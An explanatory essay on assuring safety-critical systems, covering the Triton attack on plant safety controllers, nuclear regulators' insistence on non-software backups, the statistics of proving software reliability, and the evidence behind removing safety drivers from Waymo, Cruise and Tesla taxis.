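The strongest technical argument for programmable systems is that they can test themselves between visits by a technician. Suppose that self-tests reveal 90% of the dangerous failures in the single function above, and that the plant shuts down or switches to other protection as soon as one is found. The rate of hidden failures then falls tenfold, and the function fails one demand in 2,000 instead of one in 200, which is about as good as adding the second copy. However, a controller can test its own circuits far more easily than it can test a shutdown valve that has stood open for a year. Relays can also detect some faults. A safety relay detects a welded contact, stops the machine and prevents a restart.

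Programmable systems can also reduce false trips. A single sensor that gives a false signal once in 10 years will stop the plant each time. With two sensors that can each stop the plant, false trips happen twice as often. With three sensors, the designer can require two to agree, so that a false trip needs a second sensor to fail before somebody repairs the first. If repairs take three days and failures are independent, that happens about once in 2,000 years. If a tenth of the false signals have a shared cause, it happens about once a century, which is still a tenth as often as with one sensor.

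Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces safety only slightly. With the earlier failure rates and the same 10% shared fraction, the probability of failure on demand rises from about 0.00053 to 0.00058. Engineers can wire relays to vote this way too, but a programmable controller can also compare the sensors' readings and report the one that is drifting. Fewer false trips also give operators less reason to bypass the system. IEC's 2003 edition requires a key lock or password on bypass switches.

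Another advantage of programmable systems is that they can keep records. IEC lists protective actions that have occurred and functions that somebody has bypassed among the information that operators may need to see. An owner can use these records to check the assumption that the pressure rises too high only once in 10 years. A plain relief valve keeps no such record, so an owner may not notice that it has been opening every month.

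### Triton

In 2017 intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into safety controllers at a Saudi plant that SecurityWeek identifies as Petro Rabigh. The controllers, Triconex models from Schneider Electric, monitored burner management and sulphur recovery systems. A malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according to Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm*. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, 2021) describes Triton as the first known malware meant solely to disable safety systems and cause accidents.

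The malware let the intruders take over the controllers remotely. In June a flaw in its code triggered a safety system, which stopped the plant. Staff mistakenly blamed a mechanical fault. The owners did not call in the investigators who found the malware until August, when several more systems tripped and the plant stopped again, according to a press account reposted by InfoSec News. Much like the blown fuses in Chicago, the first shutdown was a recorded demand on a safeguard, but its cause was misidentified.

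In March 2022 the US government unsealed charges against the Russian national Evgeny Gladkikh and unnamed co-conspirators, as Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the TRITON attack to the Russian research institute that employed him and warns that the group was still targeting the energy sector.

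Nobody was hurt, partly because the safety system stopped the plant both times. But the intruders were discovered through their own mistake, and an owner can't count on that. If they had disabled the controllers unnoticed and then made other equipment malfunction, the plant would have needed its safety system just when it could not respond.

The formula λT/2 does not cover this possibility because it is based on random failures. An attacker can choose when the safeguard fails and can also cause the demand on it. Two identical controllers offer little extra protection, because the same attack may work on both. Automation World's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Safety Systems* therefore treats security weaknesses as a potential common cause of failure in control and safety systems.

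A relief valve can corrode, plug or stick, but nobody can reprogram its spring over a network, so it would still respond to pressure if an intruder controlled every computer on the site. It only helps with pressure, though, and could not have replaced everything the Saudi controllers did. It also has to be big enough. If an owner fitted a smaller valve because instruments made some event too rare to consider in sizing it, an attacker who disables those instruments can make the event possible again, and the valve will be too small for it.

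### Current guidance on combining control and safety

Most of the guidance on integration concerns how much the safety system may share with the control system. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), from the 61508 Association, an industry group, compares several arrangements. In older plants, the two systems typically had separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. Many newer plants keep separate controllers but put them on one network, sometimes with a shared workstation. A few run control and safety functions in the same controller.

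A shared system needs less equipment, but the association lists several benefits of keeping control and safety separate. Separation keeps faults in the control system from affecting the safety system, and lets engineers change the control program, which they do far more often, without touching the safety program. It also makes the safety system easier to check and to defend against intruders. The risk from cyberattack grows as the systems become more integrated. Combined products can compensate in part by using diverse hardware and software inside one box. But the same people may then design and maintain both functions, so the association recommends separate teams, documents and tests.

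IEC 61511 permits a company to combine control and safety systems if it can justify the design. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, the analysis is often extensive, and the company usually ends up separating the systems completely. Britain's HSE asks companies to keep even safety functions of low or undefined integrity independent of the control system where reasonable.

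IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment, as current. That edition limited how much protection a company may attribute to its control system and set requirements for anyone who claims that instruments reduce a risk by a factor of more than 10,000, according to IEC's (2020) guide to the changes. In September 2025 EEMUA, an association of equipment users, published the second edition of its guide to applying the standard, *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (2025), with input from HSE.

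Newer guidance covers attackers more fully. BSI (2025), from Britain's national standards body, explains how companies can assess safety and cybersecurity together, and lists assumptions with measures that they can test. HSE is adopting the ISA/IEC 62443 standards as its benchmark for enhanced cybersecurity at the highest-hazard sites, according to *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a paper by Capula, a company that installs control systems.

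A third edition of IEC 61508 is also expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft adds requirements on how independent the people who check a safety system must be, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. It also rewrites the guidance on "proven in use" arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it has run for a long time without failure, and adds new examples, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. Genorma lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on both parts.

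## Nuclear reactor protection: why regulators kept a non-software backup

Makers of nuclear reactors also wanted to replace hardwired safety equipment with computers. British regulators accepted computers for shutting down a reactor, but expected a second shutdown system that ran no software, mainly because no feasible amount of testing could show that a program was as reliable as some designs needed it to be. For thirty years the US regulator also required a backup of a different kind from the main system wherever one software fault could disable a safety function. Since 2023 it has let applicants argue that a particular plant can do without one.

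### Four channels running one program

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down if measurements from the plant go outside fixed limits. Designers build it from redundant channels so that one broken part can't disable it. Britain's Sizewell B power station has two protection systems. According to Betts and Welbourne's *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (1992), each has four channels and acts when any two of them signal it to.

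Suppose each channel fails to respond to one demand in 100. Two working channels are enough, so the system fails only if at least three of the four do. If the channels fail independently, the chance of this is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million. Suppose also that all four run the same program, and that one demand in 10,000 triggers a fault in it. The fault disables every channel at once, so the system fails about 26 times as often as it would from independent failures alone.

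Common-cause failures in protection systems have been a concern since the mid-1960s, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began receiving applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s. Its staff reviewed the problem in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022). They were less worried about analogue systems, which run no software and can't combine as many functions in one device. A shared fault can also trigger safety equipment when nothing is wrong, and NRC review guidance treats this as something that could start an accident.

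Computers still had advantages over hardwired logic, since they could monitor the plant in more detail and avoid some component failures. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, describes these benefits. The group thought computers had worked well in safety-critical roles so far, but found that companies had often struggled to show, before a plant opened, that the software would be dependable enough.

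### Sizewell B and the limit of one in 10,000

Sizewell B's primary protection system is based on computers, while its secondary system instead uses magnetic logic elements called laddics. In 1991 a minister told the House of Commons that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the primary system's software operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectorate wanted proof of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from prototype to finished product.

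The inspectorate generally relied on several separate lines of argument for safety software, because none was strong enough alone. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the owner had to show that the specification was correct and that each design feature could be traced back to it. Independent assessors also had to analyse the finished code and run the complete system on realistic sequences of sensor signals. The inspectorate did not believe that anyone could calculate the reliability of a software-based system from its design.

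The owner claimed only that the computer-based primary system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. It claimed that the primary and secondary systems would both fail no more than once in 10 million demands for the most frequent faults. If the two systems fail independently, the secondary needs to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands to meet that figure, which is a modest target for simple hardware. But the combined claim depends heavily on that independence. If 1% of the primary system's failures also disabled the secondary, both would fail about once in 900,000 demands, eleven times as often as claimed.

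Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* that the reliability claims for the two systems were limited by the rates the assessing engineers had assigned to common-cause failures, not by random breakdowns of parts. In AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25, random breakdowns had been the limit instead.

In British practice, one in 10,000 became the lowest failure probability that a company could usually claim for a computer-based safety system. The study group endorsed modest claims and warned that using two different programs did not justify going beyond the limit. It wrote that claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence between software systems "are not believable".

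### The EPR's two computer systems

The French companies EDF and AREVA wanted to build the EPR, a large reactor, in Britain. Its protection relied on two computer platforms, Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000. The companies claimed that the shared processing parts of the first would fail once in 100,000 demands, and those of the second once in 10,000. They claimed that the two together would fail once in a billion demands, a rate a hundred times lower than the figure for Sizewell B, which had a hardware backup.

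The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* concluded that the separate claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The first claim exceeded the normal limit in nuclear standards and guidance, including guidance from advisers to France's regulator. The second was at the limit, but as far as the inspectors knew, its platform had not been developed to the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems.

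The inspectors also doubted that the two platforms were independent. The same company had originally developed both, and the systems were highly interconnected. Less important systems could send data and permissions to more important ones, so their faults might spread. British practice allowed a protection system to send information but not to receive it. The control room also lacked displays and manual controls of the highest safety class.

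When EDF and AREVA tested their safety case with more cautious and credible figures for software reliability, the estimated risk of the whole plant rose close to or above the regulator's basic safety limits. The companies could not simply lower their reliability claims, because the design depended on them.

In April 2009 the regulator formally raised its concerns and suggested a hardware backup as a possible solution. Olkiluoto 3, an EPR in Finland, already had one, which made it hard to argue that a backup was impractical. EDF and AREVA agreed to add a non-computerised safety system, lower their claims for the software and allow only one-way communication from the protection system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over the assessment, accepted that these changes addressed its main concerns about the architecture. Its *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*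 shows that it still required details of the backup, because the companies had promised that it would use different technology but had not yet supplied the design.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation later assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design whose secondary protection system was hardware-based from the start. The regulator judged that this gave adequate diversity. It also found significant shortfalls in the evidence of how well the main computer platform had been produced, and accepted a programme of work to correct them.

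Hardware is not automatically safer than software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a hardware system as complex as the program it replaces may be just as hard to validate. Much of the benefit of hardware comes from simplicity, since hardwired logic discourages designers from adding functions. A backup with few functions is easier to check and less likely to share a subtle design fault with the main system.

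### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The regulators doubted claims of very small failure rates because of how much testing it would take to support those claims. By the rule of three, if a program's failures are independent, testers must run it for about 3/r hours without a failure before they can rule out a failure rate of r per hour with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without failure | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
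|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A protection system acts only on demand, so its owner can test its reliability by counting simulated demands instead of hours of operation. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, the system must handle 30,000 representative demands without failing. At one minute each, that takes about three weeks. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion would take three billion demands, or about 5,700 years.

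In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure in an aircraft system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

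Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat. They then use the trend to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

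Testing is much more practical for a system that receives few inputs and can be tested faster than it normally runs. If a system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the expected wait in Butler and Finelli's calculation falls to 1.3 years. They considered this unrealistic for flight controls, which process at least ten inputs a second. They also warned that testers must establish the correct answer for every input, which often takes longer than running the program.

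Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model of complete ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. An observer must see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of a billion more. Prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed, but it has to be extremely strong. In one example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must already have believed in roughly that figure before the test began.

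Other kinds of evidence have limits too. If a development team has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in a row and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the next one succeeds at 11 in 12, which leaves far too much doubt for a claim of one in a billion. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its description, but the description may not match the real plant. Two teams can write separate programs that still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly.

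There is still reason to set a target of one in a billion, because even a critical system that met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. But it is difficult to know before the aircraft enters service whether the system meets the target.

When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), computers had become fast enough to simulate far more tests, so the doubt shifted to the simulator and the program that checks each answer. If the simulator has a 1% chance of omitting the conditions that matter, an engineer can't be much more than 99% confident in the result, however many tests the simulator runs.

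Littlewood and Strigini also noticed that people had drawn opposite conclusions from their argument. Some engineers, like Leveson, rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. Others said that since nobody could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, regulators were right to certify aircraft software without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both, and wanted regulators to state openly how much confidence the evidence supported. Many authors had reported that the pair set a universal limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but they denied ever doing so. A protection program of a few lines can support a stronger claim than a large air traffic control system. This is a fair criticism of fixed claim limits, but such limits do stop designers from fitting the software's claimed reliability to whatever the plant needs.

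### Adding prior confidence cautiously

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may have proved parts of it correct, or seen similar programs work for years. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few can justify all those probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the ones they made up can determine the result.

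Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that an assessor might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the set that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing, and reports that confidence.

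Suppose the assessor wants to claim a failure rate of at most p, which is less strict than ε, and has seen n demands without a failure. The worst case has two parts. If the software is good, its failure rate is exactly ε, the highest the statement allows. If it is bad, its failure rate is just above p, so the claim is false but the tests are as unlikely as possible to reveal it. Bayes' theorem then gives

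confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take a shutdown program for which the assessor is 80% confident of a failure rate no higher than one in 100,000, and wants to claim one in 10,000. Good software would pass 10,000 demands without a failure about 90% of the time, and the worst-case bad software about 37% of the time. The confidence after such a test is

(0.8 × 0.905) / (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) ≈ 0.91

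The test has raised the assessor's confidence from 80% to 91%. The number of demands needed to reach 95% depends strongly on the assessor's starting confidence.

| Prior confidence in one in 100,000 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An assessor who starts at 80% therefore needs little more than half the 30,000 demands in the classical calculation, while one who starts at 50% gets no reduction. The comparison is only rough because the two kinds of confidence have different meanings. For a claim of one in a billion, an assessor with 80% prior confidence in one in 10 billion still needs 1.7 billion demands, so prior knowledge does not make such extreme claims testable.

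A single failure in the 17,300 demands cuts the worst-case confidence from 95% to about 2% if the assessor in the example allows that the true failure rate could be as low as one in 10 million. Software that good would almost never fail during the test, so a failure is strong evidence that the software is worse.

The result is also conservative only if its assumptions are. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a set of beliefs can be conservative for one claim and not for another. Their calculation treats demands as independent, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the answer significantly. The prior confidence also needs evidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, proved free of safety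 faults after long use.

### When a service record counts

Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, derive the statistical conditions for a proven-in-use argument. Their requirements amount to four:

- The software must be the same. If engineers fix a bug, they should usually treat the result as a different component.
- It must run in a similar environment, with a representative mix of inputs, because the inputs determine which faults appear.
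- Users must be able to notice every failure, and must record them all, along with the time each copy was in use.
- The record must contain enough independent operation to support the claimed rate.

The Therac-20's software failed the third condition because the machine's interlocks turned dangerous errors into blown fuses. The Therac-25's record was too short to meet the fourth. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. Even if each treatment counted as an hour, the total would be a sixth of the 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure that IEC 61508 would require for its lowest safety integrity level.

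A software fix can add a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. The only way they could see to gain high confidence in a fix was to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. A company that releases an update every month may therefore never build up a long record for any one version. Researchers have developed ways to carry some of the earlier record forward. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one that assumes the change is an improvement, but an owner would need separate evidence for that.

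Software's track record may not apply to a new use, even if nobody changes the code. The Ariane 5 rocket used an entire navigation subsystem from Ariane 4, including its software. To save computing time, Ariane 4's engineers had left some variables without protection against values too large to convert. One of these variables depended on the rocket's horizontal motion, and the engineers believed its value was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

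That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and accelerated sideways much faster. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the number grew too large to convert. The main navigation computer and its backup both crashed because they ran the same code and measured the same motion. They sent diagnostic data, which the autopilot treated as real positions and speeds, and the flight failed.

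According to Schäbe and Braband, the Ariane 5 project did less testing because it regarded the software from Ariane 4 as proven. Ariane 4 flew 116 times up to 2003, and the software caused none of its three failures. Even that complete record would show only that the software probably failed on fewer than one Ariane 4 flight in 39. A hundred times as many flights would not have shown whether the software would work on Ariane 5, because none would have produced Ariane 5's acceleration.

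When the old and new settings are more alike, part of the old record can still count as evidence in the new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for automated vehicles in which the new setting has fewer adverse scenarios than the old. Even so, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

### The American change of policy

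The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its main policy on digital common-cause failures in 1993. Applicants had to consider what would happen if a shared fault disabled the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup that could perform the same function or a different one that would also protect the plant. The backup had to be unlikely to fail from the same cause, but it did not have to meet the highest safety standards. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls for critical functions.

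The policy was less strict than an outright demand for hardware, since the backup could be another digital system or, if there was time, an operator using manual controls. An industry paper still proposed using risk calculations to eliminate diverse automatic backups, but the NRC reaffirmed the policy in 2009, according to NRC slides on its history. In April 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that the diversity requirement made systems more complex, required plants to pay for extra equipment, engineering and maintenance, and discouraged them from replacing old equipment.

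This argument is serious because a backup can fail or start equipment at the wrong time, and a plant that can't afford a digital upgrade has to keep its ageing equipment running. But the argument does not show that any particular program is reliable enough to run without a backup.

In August 2022, the NRC's staff proposed a compromise in SECY-22-0076 that would let an applicant argue, on the basis of risk, that a plant did not need a diverse backup for a particular failure. The commissioners approved the change with edits in *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023), released on 25 May 2023, and gave the staff a year to finish the guidance.

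The staff expected the applicant's main evidence to be a bounding assessment. The applicant assumes a cautiously high probability of software failure, rather than estimating the actual one, and calculates how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. Suppose a function is needed once in 1,000 years, and the applicant assumes that a shared fault disables it one time in 100. If core damage always followed, the fault would cause it once in 100,000 years. If the plant's other defences prevented damage in 99 of every 100 such cases, the figure would fall to once in 10 million years, and the applicant could argue that the failure was not a significant risk. The calculation depends on those other defences being independent of the fault.

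NRC staff would not accept a numerical argument that better design had made common-cause failures in the most important systems less probable. They wrote that there was too little experience to quantify the probability of such failures, and that current risk models could not be used to compare design techniques. An applicant may still use design techniques as part of its case, but must show that they adequately prevent or limit the failure. If the failure is a significant risk and the applicant can't show this, the plant still needs a diverse backup.

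The policy therefore allows a plant to omit a backup when the plant could tolerate the software's failure. This is a much better reason than a clean service record, and the policy doesn't assume that software has become reliable enough to trust alone.

NEI also wanted risk arguments to apply to the independent displays and manual controls. The staff refused because operators without this equipment might be unable to act when the digital system failed. But NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* includes a sentence the commissioners added to let an applicant propose a different approach if the design has "a commensurate level of safety".

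NRC staff then revised their review guidance and asked for public comments. One commenter complained that the guidance used terms inconsistently and ranked systems by safety significance in a way that conflicted with other industry practice. The staff agreed about the terms but refused to limit the guidance to equipment formally classed as safety-related.

By 2026 applicants could propose a digital protection system without a diverse automatic backup, but it is unclear whether any US plant had omitted the backup this way. The data needed for a bolder policy were still incomplete. Reports of digital failures at US plants often lacked the number of demands or running hours required to calculate a failure rate.

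## Driverless taxis: removing the safety driver

Developers of driverless taxis can test their software on real hazards every day, while a person behind the wheel corrects its mistakes. They therefore gather evidence much faster than owners of nuclear protection software, which seldom faces a real emergency and has to be tested with simulated ones. Three American companies, Waymo, Cruise and Tesla, have removed the safety driver from some of their cars. Waymo published much of its method and has a strong average safety record, though California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Tesla offered little public evidence, and its cars' mileage without a monitor is too low to show whether removing the monitor was a sound decision.

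### What the safety driver does

A safety driver watches the road and takes control if the car is about to do something dangerous. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, calls this person a test driver and requires them to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take over immediately.

Safety drivers do their job badly when the car rarely needs them. In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had earlier removed two other safeguards by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one and disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

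When an attentive safety driver corrects the software's error in time, the error doesn't appear in the crash record. Developers can partly correct for this by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports such simulations for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in Arizona with safety drivers. Over those miles and another 65,000 driverless miles, the cars had 18 real collisions and minor contacts. The simulations added 29 that the safety drivers had probably prevented, so counting only real contacts would have missed about 60% of the total. The accuracy of such simulations depends on their assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

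### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the report. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

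Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them builds up about 70 times as fast.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no worse | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

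Waiting for a perfect record is unrealistic, even with a very good car. A car with a fifth of the human injury rate would still have about a 45% chance of at least one injury in 3.9 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Companies with large fleets therefore compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale. Strigini agrees in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). He points out that their calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes, but developers update their software often.

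RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that releasing cars before they are proven safe might get them to human-level safety sooner and save more lives overall, although public anger over early crashes could stop the industry. Keeping a safety driver in every car would make a taxi service about as expensive as an ordinary one, so a company that waits for proof before removing them will probably stay small and learn slowly.

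### Waymo's evidence

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed its safety drivers one place and one type of road at a time. It opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In San Francisco, employees were the first to ride without a driver, in 2022. Employees began taking driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in January 2024, and Waymo opened freeway trips to paying passengers in three areas in November 2025.

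Waymo has described how it decides that a car is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into the car's hardware, its driving behaviour and the operations that support it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a safety case. Before a release, Waymo predicts the remaining risk from tests and simulations, and afterwards it checks the prediction against what happens on the road. But Waymo's own managers judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the papers omit most of the thresholds for passing, so an outsider can't check a particular decision.

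In one test, Waymo compared its software with a better-than-average driver. For *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) rebuilt fatal crashes from Arizona in simulation and put the software in the place of the driver who had to react. The software prevented 75% of the collisions, while a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger prevented 62.5%. The test included too few crashes to establish that the software was better, but it did at least about as well as the modeled driver.

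The record since safety drivers were removed is much larger. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

In an earlier analysis covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo's researchers build a "comparable" human benchmark. They take police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They then raise the human figure because people don't report every injury crash to the police. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% go unreported.

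Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo would then have had 180, a reduction of 82%. Chance alone could move Waymo's count by about 26 either way, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. The estimate of human crashes affects the result more than chance does. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, it would fall to 680 and the reduction to 74%. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if it had overstated the human rate more than fivefold, which seems very unlikely.

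The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and teenage drivers, so a sober professional would probably do better than its average. The 82% figure compares Waymo with ordinary drivers in ordinary cars, rather than with a Waymo car that has a safety driver. A test of equivalence like the one EASA applied to the second pilot would compare the same car with and without the safety driver.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars prevent them. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo stopped in San Francisco traffic. If Waymo's cars prevent most minor crashes, they probably prevent many deaths too, but that is an inference from minor crashes to fatal ones.

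### Cruise and the second movement

In September 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human taxi-app drivers would have had in similar conditions. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

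The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a blow to the side of the car. The software was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible in most crashes but disastrous when somebody is under the car. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and not driven on without checking. A safety driver would therefore probably have prevented the dragging, although not the first impact. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver by then, but few of those miles could have tested what a car does just after hitting a person.

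Cruise made matters worse by failing to mention the dragging to regulators. Its staff met DMV officials the next day, and the DMV later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had meant to show the full video but had trouble with their internet connection. They did not mention the dragging aloud and relied on the video to show it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

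On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver in the seat, so the DMV had in effect restored the safeguard. In November 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month.

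### Tesla's removal of its monitors

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car, usually in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company was removing these monitors, but the change took much longer than the announcement implied. Seven months later, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), citing The Verge, reported that the Austin service appeared to be fully driverless. Its evidence came from Ethan McKanna, who runs a website that tracks the cars. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, also reported this only as a possibility.

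Tesla's best-known safety figures come from its customers' cars, which use its Full Self-Driving software under a human driver's supervision. The company says these cars have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if that comparison is fair, it measures the software and the driver together, so the driver can mask the software's errors, as the Therac-20's interlocks masked errors in its software. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a critic of the company, argues that the safety records of both the customers' cars and the taxis are getting worse. Part of the reason may be that city streets made up 42% of the customers' miles by October 2026, up from 36% a year earlier. City driving is harder, so the average over all roads can get worse without any change in the software.

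The best evidence on removing the safety monitor is the distance Tesla's taxis have driven without one. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 miles by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. At the national rate, human drivers would cause less than one injury in a million miles. Even if Tesla's taxis had injured nobody in that distance, the 95% upper limit on their injury rate would be nearly four times the human rate, compared with about ten times at the July distance.

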